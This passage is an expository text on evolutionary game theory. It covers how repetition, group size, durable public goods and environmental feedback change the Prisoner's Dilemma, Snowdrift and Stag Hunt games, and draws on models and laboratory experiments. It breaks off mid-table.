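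Signalling in the Prisoner's Dilemma also depends on assortment. When Abolhasani and colleagues simplified their model by treating signals and responses as independent, it could still explain cooperation in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed. It recovered only when they restored the correlations that arise from rare signals, inheritance and local clusters. While a signal is rare, most of its senders may descend from the same recent mutant and share its response rule, so those who send the signal also tend to cooperate with others who send it. As the signal spreads, mutation and exploiters break that link, and cooperators must rely on another signal that is still rare.

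## Repeated play turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

Players who meet the same partner repeatedly can keep cooperating with those who cooperate back and stop cooperating with everyone else. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous after winning both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised from 1978 onwards.

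### Tit-for-tat against always defecting

Suppose each pair plays the running Prisoner's Dilemma for n rounds, and that everyone either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3 per round. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the defector earns 5 in the first round and the other player 0, and after that both defect and earn 1 per round. The totals are:

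| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3n | n − 1 |
| Always defect | n + 4 | n |

Tit-for-tat's advantage when rare is (n − 1) − n = −1, however long the game lasts, because a lone reciprocator loses only the first round. Its advantage when common is 3n − (n + 4) = 2n − 4, which grows with every extra round. Once that is positive, the game is a Stag Hunt, and the formula for the mixed equilibrium gives a threshold of

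x* = 1/(2n − 3).

With four rounds, tit-for-tat spreads if more than one fifth of the population plays it. With ten rounds, one in seventeen is enough.

With one or two rounds, the outcome is still that of a Prisoner's Dilemma. At n = 2, a defector among reciprocators earns 6, the same as they do, and earns more than they do if other defectors are present. For reciprocators to earn more than a lone defector, n must exceed (T − P)/(R − P), which equals 1 + (T − R)/(R − P). A defector who meets a reciprocator gains T − R in the first round and loses R − P in each later one, so (T − R)/(R − P) later rounds cancel the gain. Nowak and colleagues calculate how many rounds are needed for weak selection to favour a single tit-for-tat mutant. In a large population, n must exceed 3, as the one-third law implies, but it must exceed 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

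The number of rounds has to be uncertain. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, someone who plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against a tit-for-tat player, compared with 30 for playing tit-for-tat throughout. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, the ninth is effectively the last, and the same reasoning eliminates cooperation in every earlier round. The usual remedy is to have another round follow each one with probability d. The average number of rounds is then n = 1/(1 − d), and the matrix stays the same because the expected totals depend only on n. An average of four rounds corresponds to d = 3/4, and an average of ten to d = 0.9.

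The same calculation works for any of the games. Repetition leaves tit-for-tat's advantage when rare at S − P and adds (n − 1)(R − P) to its advantage when common. On the map of games, it moves a game straight to the right:

| Average rounds | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone defects | Stable mixture at 2/3 | Threshold at 2/3 |
| 2 | Everyone defects | Everyone plays tit-for-tat | Threshold at 2/5 |
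| 4 | Threshold at 1/5 | Everyone plays tit-for-tat | Threshold at 2/9 |
| 10 | Threshold at 1/17 | Everyone plays tit-for-tat | Threshold at 2/21 |

A move to the right does not raise a lone cooperator's payoff, so it can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt but not into Harmony. The same move turns Snowdrift into Harmony, but only as long as nobody cooperates unconditionally.

### A problem transformed

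Skyrms reads Thomas Hobbes's answer to the "Foole" in *Leviathan* in this way. The Foole thinks it reasonable to break agreements when he would gain by it. Hobbes replies that the Foole has overlooked the future, because nobody will deal with him again. Skyrms models this argument as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and another round follows with probability 0.6. Players either always defect or use a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. Over the whole game, two trigger players average 7.5 each, and a defector who meets one averages 7. A trigger player who meets a defector averages 4, while two defectors average 5 each.

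This is a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3, the same as in the running example. A player who considers only the worst case still defects, because defecting guarantees at least 5 and cooperating guarantees only 4. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds doesn't solve the problem of cooperation but changes it into one where people need some confidence in each other. If the probability of another round is below one half, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

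The argument is correct, but Skyrms's numbers make the remaining problem look harder than it often is. In this game the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so cooperation becomes risk dominant once the average length exceeds three rounds, and with ten rounds the threshold is one ninth. An ordinary Stag Hunt has no number of rounds that can be raised to lower the threshold. A low threshold also makes the other remedies for a Stag Hunt easier to apply. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, by the assortment formula, tit-for-tat can invade defectors from any starting share if r is above 1/(2n + 1), which is one third for a single round, one ninth for four rounds and about one twentieth for ten.

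If Skyrms is right about what repetition leaves unsolved, talking should help in the repeated game but fail where players are still tempted to defect. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, by Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, reports an experiment close to this test. In a repeated game where cooperation was possible but very risky, fewer than 1 per cent of choices were cooperative once play was under way if players could not communicate. When they could chat freely beforehand, 95 per cent cooperated at the start and 80 per cent kept cooperating. In another version, where cooperation was no longer a robust equilibrium, chatting did not produce lasting cooperation.

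The success of talk is a little surprising, because Aumann expected promises to have no effect in games like this repeated one. Over four rounds of the running game, a defector earns 8 from a partner who plays tit-for-tat and 4 from one who defects, so even a player who plans to defect has reason to promise cooperation. Free conversation apparently reassures people despite this incentive.

### Unconditional cooperators and mistakes

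The matrix above contains only two strategies, and the cooperative equilibrium of the Stag Hunt it describes can become unstable when others are available. The most damaging addition is unconditional cooperation. Unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much among tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat players do, so they can become common by chance. With ten rounds, a defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 30. Defectors can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population. With four rounds, the threshold is one third. It rises with the number of rounds but never exceeds one half.

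Mistakes also lower the payoff tit-for-tat players get from each other. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives their average payoff in a very long game as (R + S + T + P)/4. In the running game that is 2.25 per round instead of 3, even if mistakes are rare. An unconditional cooperator in the same population earns close to 3, because it keeps cooperating after a mistake and so never starts a cycle of retaliation. Selection, and not only chance, therefore replaces tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation, which defectors can invade.

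Imhof and colleagues worked out which strategy a large population with very rare mutations ends up playing, using additive payoffs with benefit b and cost c. If only tit-for-tat and always-defect are available, the population ends up playing tit-for-tat whenever b exceeds c. If unconditional cooperation is also available, the population ends up defecting, however large the benefit. Unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, and defectors then replace the cooperators. In a large population, both steps are far more likely than a return from defection.

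In their model, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player who defects by mistake earns T and keeps defecting, which prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift. However, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a defector every other round, so the defector earns (T + P)/2 per round. The strategy resists defectors only if this is less than R, which with additive payoffs means b > 2c.

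When all four strategies are available, win-stay, lose-shift takes over under the same condition, and defectors take over below that threshold. For a population of 10,000 with c = 1, Imhof and colleagues calculate 92 per cent defectors at b = 2 and 97 per cent win-stay, lose-shift at b = 2.5. Tit-for-tat never accounts for more than 2 per cent, but without it the threshold for b would be at least 3c, because win-stay, lose-shift would have to displace defectors unaided. The running Prisoner's Dilemma is exactly on the border, since (5 + 1)/2 equals 3, and mistakes tip it slightly towards the defectors.

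These answers depend on which strategies the modeller allows. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, the share of defectors at b = 1.5 fell from 97 to 36 per cent, and nearly all the rest played the generous strategy. When it forgave half of all defections, the share of defectors was 98 per cent. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) object to hand-picked sets in general, pointing out that the usual trio of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection contains two cooperative strategies and one uncooperative one. When they allowed every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation fell only modestly.

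The Stag Hunt matrix correctly shows when reciprocators can get started among defectors, but it is a poor guide to how long they will last.

### The basin of always defecting

In the laboratory, where people play for an hour and not for thousands of generations, starting is most of the problem. The threshold then has a direct use as a prediction. It is the lowest probability of meeting a reciprocator at which it pays to be one, and economists call it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. For a game that continues with probability d, it is

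(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)/(1 − d) − (T − P)].

If (R − P)/(1 − d) is no larger than T − P, defecting is the better choice whatever a player believes the other will do, and defection's basin has size 1. The formula is the same whether the reciprocators play tit-for-tat or the unforgiving trigger strategy, because the two behave alike against each other and against defectors.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how people's choices change with experience. They ran 18 sessions with 266 undergraduates at New York University. The payoffs in points were S = 12, T = 50 and P = 25, while R was 32, 40 or 48, and d was 1/2 or 3/4. Each of the six combinations of R and d had three sessions. Players switched to a new random partner after every repeated game, and they played between 23 and 77 of these games.

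For d = 3/4 and R = 40, the formula gives 13/(13 + 60 − 25), or 0.27. The table lists all six treatments in order of basin size. The cooperation rates are for the first round of each repeated game, and the last column is an estimate of how many players were always defecting late in the session:

| d | R | Basin of always defecting | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation over all games | Always defecting, late in session |
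|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% | 91% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% | 66% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% | 76% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% | 49% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% | 0% |

Beginners hardly responded to the difference between the games. They cooperated less with d = 3/4 and R = 40 than with d = 1/2 and R = 40, although the longer game is much more favourable to cooperation. As players gained experience, cooperation rates diverged, and treatments with smaller basins of defection had more cooperation, with one exception. Between the treatments with basins of 0.81 and 0.72, the longer game had more cooperation despite its larger basin.

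The first-game figures also allow a rough test of the threshold, if we assume that people who open with cooperation are reciprocators. Cooperation started below the threshold and fell in the three treatments with the largest basins, and it started above the threshold and rose in the treatments with basins of 0.27 and 0.16. The treatment with a basin of 0.38 was an exception, because 57 per cent cooperated at first but only 39 per cent did so over all games. The one-shot stag hunts of Dal Bó and colleagues had similar exceptions, all of which were also shifts away from cooperation.

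Players who had already played more than 110 rounds cooperated in the first round of a repeated game 5.5 per cent of the time when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. They did so 22 per cent of the time when it was an equilibrium but the basin of attraction of always defecting was larger than one half, and 71 per cent of the time when that basin was smaller than one half and cooperation was therefore risk dominant. Even when cooperation was risk dominant, it ended lower than it had begun in three of nine sessions.

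### What many experiments show together

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 32 treatments, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. By the seventh repeated game, people cooperated in the first round 56 per cent of the time if cooperation was risk dominant and 16 per cent if it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation was common only where the basin of attraction of always defecting was very small.

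The survey also explains why researchers once doubted that repetition increased cooperation much. Early experiments had people play only one repeated game, and the effect of repetition grows with experience. For one set of payoffs, the pooled estimates imply that raising d from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by only 14 percentage points in a person's first repeated game, but by 39 points in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

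The effect of the payoff S is separate evidence for using the basin to predict cooperation, rather than just asking whether cooperation can be an equilibrium. S doesn't affect the minimum length (T − P)/(R − P), but it does affect the basin. In the running game with four rounds on average, lowering S from 0 to −15 leaves the minimum at two rounds but raises the threshold from 1/5 to 4/5. Cooperation was low in experiments where cooperating alone had a very low payoff, as one would expect if players worry about their partners' intentions, like stag hunters. The data don't show whether basin size is the best measure of that worry, because in the treatments tried so far it is closely correlated with a rival measure, the amount by which d exceeds the level needed for risk dominance.

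Luck with partners also affects cooperation. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. They also cooperated more after an unusually long game, although the length of one game does not affect the length of the next.

Always defecting, tit-for-tat and the trigger strategy together accounted for a majority of players in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift, which won in the model of Imhof and colleagues, was never common, and unconditional cooperators were rare in nearly every treatment. The reduction to two strategies therefore describes behaviour in an hour-long laboratory session fairly well, although it is a poor model of long-run evolution.

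### Taking turns in Snowdrift

The two-strategy matrix gives the wrong result for repeated Snowdrift. In it, tit-for-tat drives out defectors, but the matrix omits unconditional cooperators, who earn more against defectors than tit-for-tat does. When a tit-for-tat player retaliates against a driver who won't shovel, both stay stuck in the snow. Over four rounds of the running example, a tit-for-tat player earns 2 from a defector, all of it in the first round, while an unconditional cooperator earns 8.

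Ramazi and Cao (2019) analysed a population with four strategies in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*: the three discussed so far and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's previous move. They proved that the old mixture of unconditional cooperators and defectors stays stable whatever the payoffs and however many rounds there are. With the payoffs used so far, two thirds of this mixture are still cooperators. Its members earn 10.7 each over four rounds, while a rare player of either kind of tit-for-tat earns 8.7. Repetition can still lead to more cooperation from other starting points.

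Repetition also lets players take turns. When tit-for-tat meets its suspicious version, one player shovels in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, and each averages (T + S)/2. If drivers who shovel together split the work, as in the running game, this average equals R, so taking turns and shovelling together give the same payoff. If two shovellers get in each other's way and R drops to 2.5, taking turns gives a higher average payoff of 3.

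Selection among these four strategies can raise the average payoff only part of the way to 3 per round. With R = 2.5 and four rounds, there are two stable outcomes. One is the old mixture, in which four drivers in seven always shovel and everyone averages 2.29 per round. The other is a mixture of six parts tit-for-tat to one part suspicious tit-for-tat, which averages 2.57. This second mixture falls short of 3 because two ordinary tit-for-tat players can't decide who should rest first, so they both shovel every round.

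### Simulations of all four games

A player who can choose at random can break that tie. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations whose players could use such strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony games. A strategy with one round of memory consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A strategy with two rounds of memory has sixteen. Every probability stays at least slightly above 0 and at least slightly below 1, so all players occasionally make mistakes.

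In each generation, every individual picks a random partner and plays an infinitely repeated game. Each individual may then revise its strategy. With a small probability, the mutation rate, it adopts a new random strategy. Otherwise, it compares itself with a random role model and is more likely to copy one that earned more. New strategies often contain probabilities close to 0 or 1, because most of the effective strategies do.

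With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 individuals and a rate of 0.01, strategies with one round of memory reached the highest possible payoff in all the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Harmony games. Strategies with two rounds of memory also reached it in Snowdrift, and in repeated runs they reached it in all 289 games on the map. The population settled on steady cooperation where R was above (T + S)/2 and on taking turns where R was below it.

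Nowak traces the failure of one-round memory in Snowdrift to the "Hold-trap". Suppose two shovellers obstruct each other so badly that R is only 1.5, with S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0 as before. Two strategies can achieve the best average payoff of 3. Both toss a coin whenever the two drivers have just done the same thing. Once one is shovelling and the other resting, "swappers" change roles every round, while "holders" keep their roles until someone makes a mistake. Swapping is stable but holding is not, because a driver who shovels only after shovelling alone in the previous round nearly always ends up resting against a holder and earns close to 4. When everyone adopts this strategy, two resting drivers stay stuck until one makes a mistake. Pairs spend about half their rounds stuck this way, which halves the average payoff to 1.5, and swappers can't invade.

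Populations fall into the trap because holders do slightly better than swappers against random strategies, and so get ahead early on. Populations that started with swappers stayed efficient in every game. Nowak finds the trap only where S is greater than R, so that a lone cooperator earns more than one who has help. The upper left quadrant of the map includes such games, but the usual Snowdrift game is not one of them, because its R is above S. Even with R = 2.5, one round of memory is enough for the drivers to learn to take turns.

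### Do the payoffs have to be favourable?

Earlier work on repeated games mostly concluded that cooperation needs a benefit well above its cost, as in Imhof and colleagues' condition b > 2c. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already found that frequent mutation relaxes this requirement (*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, 2023), but they studied only additive payoffs and populations of at most 200. In Nowak's larger populations the requirement nearly disappears, with cooperation remaining high at costs of up to 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

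The reason is the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Frequent mutation shortens periods of defection at any population size because it supplies reciprocators who can invade. In a small population it also shortens periods of cooperation, but in a large one it maintains a varied community of reciprocators, which slows the drift and keeps defectors out for longer. With 1,000 individuals, strong selection and additive payoffs close to the limit, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05. At higher rates, mutation overwhelmed selection. The older studies typically assumed small populations and very rare mutations, the conditions under which cooperation is most fragile.

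This shows that reciprocity does not need generous payoffs in principle, but in practice it depends on other conditions. When new strategies did not favour probabilities near 0 and 1, few games reached the maximum. A mutation rate of 1 per cent is believable for people who experiment with their behaviour, but high for a gene. Most importantly, Nowak's main simulations use games that never end. With additive payoffs, tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if the average number of rounds exceeds b/(b − c). This threshold is two rounds when the benefit b is twice the cost c, and 333 when the cost is 99.7 per cent of the benefit. The students in New York played two or four rounds on average with each partner, and their cooperation depended mostly on the payoffs.

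## Larger groups and payoffs that change with the population

The games so far have two players and four fixed payoffs. Many cooperative tasks involve larger groups, and people's actions often change their later payoffs, as when heavy fishing depletes a stock. Either feature can give one population both a threshold and a stable mixture. A two-player game with fixed payoffs and players who meet at random never has both.

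### Why groups allow more mixed equilibria

In a two-player game, the cooperator's advantage is linear in x, so it crosses zero at most once and there is at most one mixed equilibrium.

In a group of N, a player has N − 1 partners, and any number of them may cooperate. Let aⱼ be what the player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when j partners cooperate. In random groups of three, the cooperator's average advantage is

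(1 − x)²a₀ + 2x(1 − x)a₁ + x²a₂.

This is a parabola, which can cross zero twice. In groups of N, the curve can cross zero up to N − 1 times, but Descartes' rule of signs limits the crossings to at most the number of times the gains a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on change sign. Two mixed equilibria therefore require gains that change sign at least twice. For example, cooperating may give a lower payoff than defecting when few partners cooperate, a higher payoff when more do, and a lower payoff again when still more do.

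*Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) quotes the biologist William Hamilton, who compared the step from two players to many with the step from a headache to sea-sickness.

### Growing and shrinking benefits

*Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, 2005) describes a group game in which the gains change sign at most once. Each cooperator pays a cost c. The first cooperator in a group creates a benefit b, the second adds wb, the third w²b, and so on, and all N members share the total equally. If w is below 1, each further cooperator adds less than the last, as when extra food reaches cells that are already well fed. If w is above 1, each adds more, as when the rate of a chemical reaction rises faster than the concentration of its reactants.

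A player with j cooperating partners gains (b/N)wʲ − c by cooperating. Averaged over random groups, the advantage is

(b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c.

It equals b/N − c when cooperators are rare and (b/N)w^(N−1) − c when they are common. In between it only rises or only falls, so there is still at most one mixed equilibrium, at

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w).

With N = 5 and b = 10, the first cooperator's contribution is worth 2 to each member, and the outcomes are:

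| Factor w | Cost c = 1.5 | Cost c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Snowdrift, stable mixture at 0.35 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.9 | Snowdrift, stable mixture at 0.69 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 | Harmony | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.1 | Harmony | Stag Hunt, threshold at 0.57 |
| 1.2 | Harmony | Stag Hunt, threshold at 0.29 |

Changing w alone produces only two of the four games. If a lone cooperator's own share of the benefit covers the cost, the game is Snowdrift or Harmony. Otherwise it is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. When w is 1, the payoffs are additive, so neither Snowdrift nor the Stag Hunt can occur, as with additive payoffs in the two-player game.

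Within any mixed group, a defector earns c more than a cooperator, because both receive the same benefit but only the cooperator contributes. This is true even in Harmony, where cooperators take over. They take over because a cooperator's own contribution adds to what its group receives, so cooperators are on average in more productive groups than defectors.

Larger groups dilute each contribution. With c/b = 0.2 and w = 0.8, everyone cooperates in groups of three, 36 per cent do in groups of four, and nobody does in groups of five or more. Hauert concludes that smaller groups favour cooperation, but with w = 1.2 this holds only up to groups of about thirteen. The threshold share of cooperators rises from 0.19 in groups of six to 0.41 in groups of twelve, then falls beyond thirteen because the last cooperators in a very large group add so much benefit.

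### A Stag Hunt for groups

When lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park hunt in groups, some drive prey from both sides towards one or two others lying in wait. This takes at least three lionesses, and four do it better. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) modelled tasks like this one, which require a minimum number of cooperators, M.

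Each cooperator contributes c. If at least M members of the group cooperate, the contributions are worth F times their total, and all N members share the result equally. With fewer than M cooperators, the contributions are wasted. What a player gains by cooperating depends on how many partners do:

- With fewer than M − 1 cooperating partners, the player loses c.
- With exactly M − 1, the player's contribution makes everyone's count, and the gain is MFc/N − c.
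- With M or more, the player adds only one more contribution, and the gain is Fc/N − c.

The cooperator's average advantage is therefore c[(F/N)R(x) − 1], where R(x) is the probability that at least M partners cooperate plus M times the probability that exactly M − 1 do. Mixed equilibria occur where R(x) = N/F.

R(x) is 0 when nobody cooperates and 1 when everybody does. Its slope has the same sign as M − Nx, so it climbs to a peak above 1 at x = M/N and then falls back to 1. As Pacheco and colleagues prove in a supplement to the paper, for M between 2 and N − 1 there are two mixed equilibria when

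1/R(M/N) < F/N < 1.

The lower equilibrium is a threshold and the upper one is a stable mixture. If F/N is below this range, cooperators always die out. If it is above 1, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting even when everyone else cooperates, so only the threshold remains and the game is an ordinary Stag Hunt.

The smallest example is a boat with three people in which two must row. Let rowing cost 1 and let F = 2.4, so that each rower's effort is worth 0.8 to everyone once two people row. A person who rows loses 1 if neither of the others rows, gains 0.6 if one does, and loses 0.2 if both do. The advantage of rowing is

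−(1 − x)² + 1.2x(1 − x) − 0.2x² = −1 + 3.2x − 2.4x²,

which is zero at x = 1/2 and x = 5/6. A population that starts with fewer than half rowing ends up with nobody rowing. One that starts with more than half ends up with five sixths rowing. Near the lower equilibrium people play a Stag Hunt, since each needs a partner, and near the upper one they play Snowdrift, since each would rather let the other two row. The average payoff in the stable mixture is 1.11, compared with 1.4 if everyone rowed.

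Raising F to 2.7 lowers the threshold to 0.39 and raises the stable share to 0.94. Adding people to the group has the opposite effect if the task stays the same. With M = 2 and F = 3.5, the equilibria are:

| Group size N | Threshold | Outcome above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | Everyone cooperates |
| 4 | 0.33 | Stable mixture at 0.73 |
| 5 | None | Everyone defects from any start |

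Larger groups don't hurt cooperation if the minimum number of rowers and the multiplier F grow with them. With F = 4.8, a boat for six that needs four rowers has a threshold of 0.45 and a stable mixture at 0.89, both slightly better for cooperators than in the boat for three.

These results assume a very large population. If the whole population forms a single group, everyone receives the same benefit but only the cooperators contribute, so defectors always earn more. Pacheco and colleagues calculate how this effect weakens as the population grows, for groups of ten with M = 5 and F = 12. In a population of 10, cooperators are always at a disadvantage. In a population of 20, they have an advantage only when they make up about half of it, and at 40 the threshold seen in large populations has appeared. An entire Amish community building a church is close to the single-group case, and Souza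 and colleagues note that communities often enforce participation in such work.

### Snowdrift at a crossroads

Souza and colleagues extend Snowdrift to N drivers who meet at a blocked crossroads. If anyone shovels, everyone gets home and earns b, and the shovellers split the cost c. The task's value is fixed, so further shovellers reduce one another's work but add nothing to the benefit. With b = 4 and c = 2, as in the running example, the stable mixtures are:

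| Group size | Share who shovel | Chance that nobody shovels | Average payoff | Payoff if all shovel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 2.80 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 2.83 | 3.8 |

The expected number of shovellers is about 1.3 per group, whatever the group's size. But a larger group is more likely to stay stuck, because the number of shovellers varies more from group to group. Drivers in larger groups still earn slightly more, since a smaller share of them shovel, but their earnings fall further short of what they would get if everyone cooperated.

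This game has no threshold because a single shoveller is enough. Souza and colleagues then require at least M shovellers, and anyone who shovels wastes c/M if too few others do. With three drivers and M = 2, the stable share of shovellers rises from 0.44 to 0.90, but a threshold appears at 0.15. Populations that start above it earn 3.23 on average, compared with 2.75 when one shoveller was enough, because each driver's help more often decides whether the drift is cleared.

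When the task requires a minimum number of cooperators, the group versions of Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt thus have the same pair of equilibria. Full cooperation is also stable in the Stag Hunt if the multiplier F is large enough, but in Snowdrift someone always gains by leaving the work to the others, unless the task requires everyone.

### Coordination in large groups

Tasks that require everyone are the hardest to start. Suppose a hare is worth b whatever the others do and a share of the stag is worth a, but all N hunters must take part. Hunting stag pays if x^(N−1) is greater than b/a, so the threshold is

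x* = (b/a)^(1/(N−1)).

If a stag share is worth twice as much as a hare, the threshold is 0.5 for two hunters, 0.84 for five and 0.95 for fifteen.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested a game of this kind in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium, and everyone earns most at 7. Groups of 14 to 16 people nevertheless fell to a minimum of 1 within a few rounds, while most pairs who stayed together reached 7. One reason is that raising effort by one step costs 10 cents and brings in 20 only if everyone else also makes the extra effort, so the chance of that must be at least one half for a player to break even on average. In a pair, the partner must therefore make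 the extra effort with a probability of one half, while in a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen must do so with a probability of about 95 per cent if they choose independently.

Ten people may still be too few to show what happens in a market or a city. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, had people play a bank run game, in which depositors do best if they all leave their money in the bank but want to withdraw it if enough others do. When leaving the money was risky enough, larger groups always ended in the inferior equilibrium, unlike groups of ten. Smaller groups sometimes used public announcements as a signal to coordinate on, but the larger ones never did. Theory did not predict these effects of group size. Most laboratory stag hunts, including those of Dal Bó and colleagues, involved small groups,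 so they may overstate how often large populations reach the better outcome.

### Public goods that last

In all these games, payoffs depend only on who cooperates now, but some goods, such as enzymes, nests and bridges, last long after they are made. In *The Durability of Public Goods*, Brown and Taddei (2007) let payoffs depend on the current stock of a good, which cooperators add to and which decays over time. If the good decays quickly, the stock follows the share of cooperators and the usual results hold, but if it decays slowly, the population's history also matters.

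In a Stag Hunt with R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0, cooperation usually spreads when more than half the population cooperates. But if the stock of the public good changes slowly and starts at zero, even a population with 90 per cent cooperators ends up all defecting, because cooperators die out before they have built up enough of the good. Because the stock changes slowly, starting with a large one can also save a small group of cooperators, so it matters whether invaders bring their public good with them. In Snowdrift, a slow stock makes the population overshoot the stable mixture and swing around it before settling.

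Greater durability can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With T = 1.1 and the other payoffs as before, full cooperation becomes stable once the good decays at less than 80 per cent of the original rate. Full cooperators then maintain a stock at least a quarter larger.

### Resources that cooperators restore

Cooperators may instead become more successful as conditions get worse. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of a fishery, where the rewards of heavy and light fishing depend on the size of the stock, and the stock depends on how many boats fish heavily. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, describe such a resource with a number n, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is full. The payoffs shift in proportion to n between those of a harmony game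 at 0 and those of a Prisoner's Dilemma at 1. The resource itself changes at the rate

n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is how fast cooperators restore it relative to how fast defectors deplete it. It grows when the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ).

When the resource is full, defectors spread and deplete it. Depletion turns the game into Harmony, so cooperators return and restore the resource, which brings back the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether this leads to lasting cycles depends on a condition that Weitz and colleagues derive by comparing the advantages at the two extremes. In the notation used so far, cycles grow if

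(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀),

where 1 marks the payoffs with a full resource and 0 those with a depleted one.

The condition has a simple meaning on the map of games. As the resource changes, the game moves along a straight line between the Harmony and Prisoner's Dilemma quadrants. The inequality holds exactly when that line passes through the Stag Hunt quadrant. In the table, the game with a full resource is the running Prisoner's Dilemma, θ is 2, and only the game with a depleted resource differs:

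| Advantage when rare, resource depleted | Advantage when common, resource depleted | Game in between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Snowdrift, for n from 1/3 to 2/3 | Settles at one third cooperators, n = 5/9 |
| 1 | 2 | None, as both advantages change sign at n = 1/2 | Cycles whose size depends on the start |
| 1 | 4 | Stag Hunt, for n from 1/2 to 2/3 | Cycles that keep growing |

Snowdrift damps the swings because it corrects departures from a mixture, whereas the Stag Hunt amplifies those departures. When the resource changes slowly, the Stag Hunt also delays each reversal. In the last row, a cooperating population stays above the threshold as the resource n recovers past 1/2, so defectors can't spread until n exceeds 2/3. A defecting population stays below the threshold as n declines, so cooperators can't return until n falls below 1/2.

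The middle row is Weitz and colleagues' first example, in which depletion exactly reverses the advantage of defecting. Its steady cycles disappear with the slightest change to the payoffs. The growing cycles are more robust, but each one brings the population closer to losing a strategy, and a finite population without mutation would eventually lose one. Lin and Weitz (2019) did find cycles in simulations of separate individuals under some rules for how payoffs change behaviour. When individuals interacted only locally, waves of cooperators could spread through the population.

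If cooperating alone gives no higher payoff than defecting, even when the resource is depleted, cooperation doesn't recover. A population of defectors with no resource left is then stable, so Weitz and colleagues conclude that avoiding this tragedy requires an incentive to cooperate when others defect.

### Feedback without a delay

A cycle requires the resource to lag behind behaviour. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, remove the lag by setting the state of the environment equal to the current share of cooperators. As in the first example of Weitz and colleagues, a fully depleted environment reverses the advantage of defecting. The rate of change becomes the usual one multiplied by 2x − 1, so selection runs backwards whenever fewer than half the population cooperate. The running games then have these outcomes:

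| Game with a full resource | Without feedback | With immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
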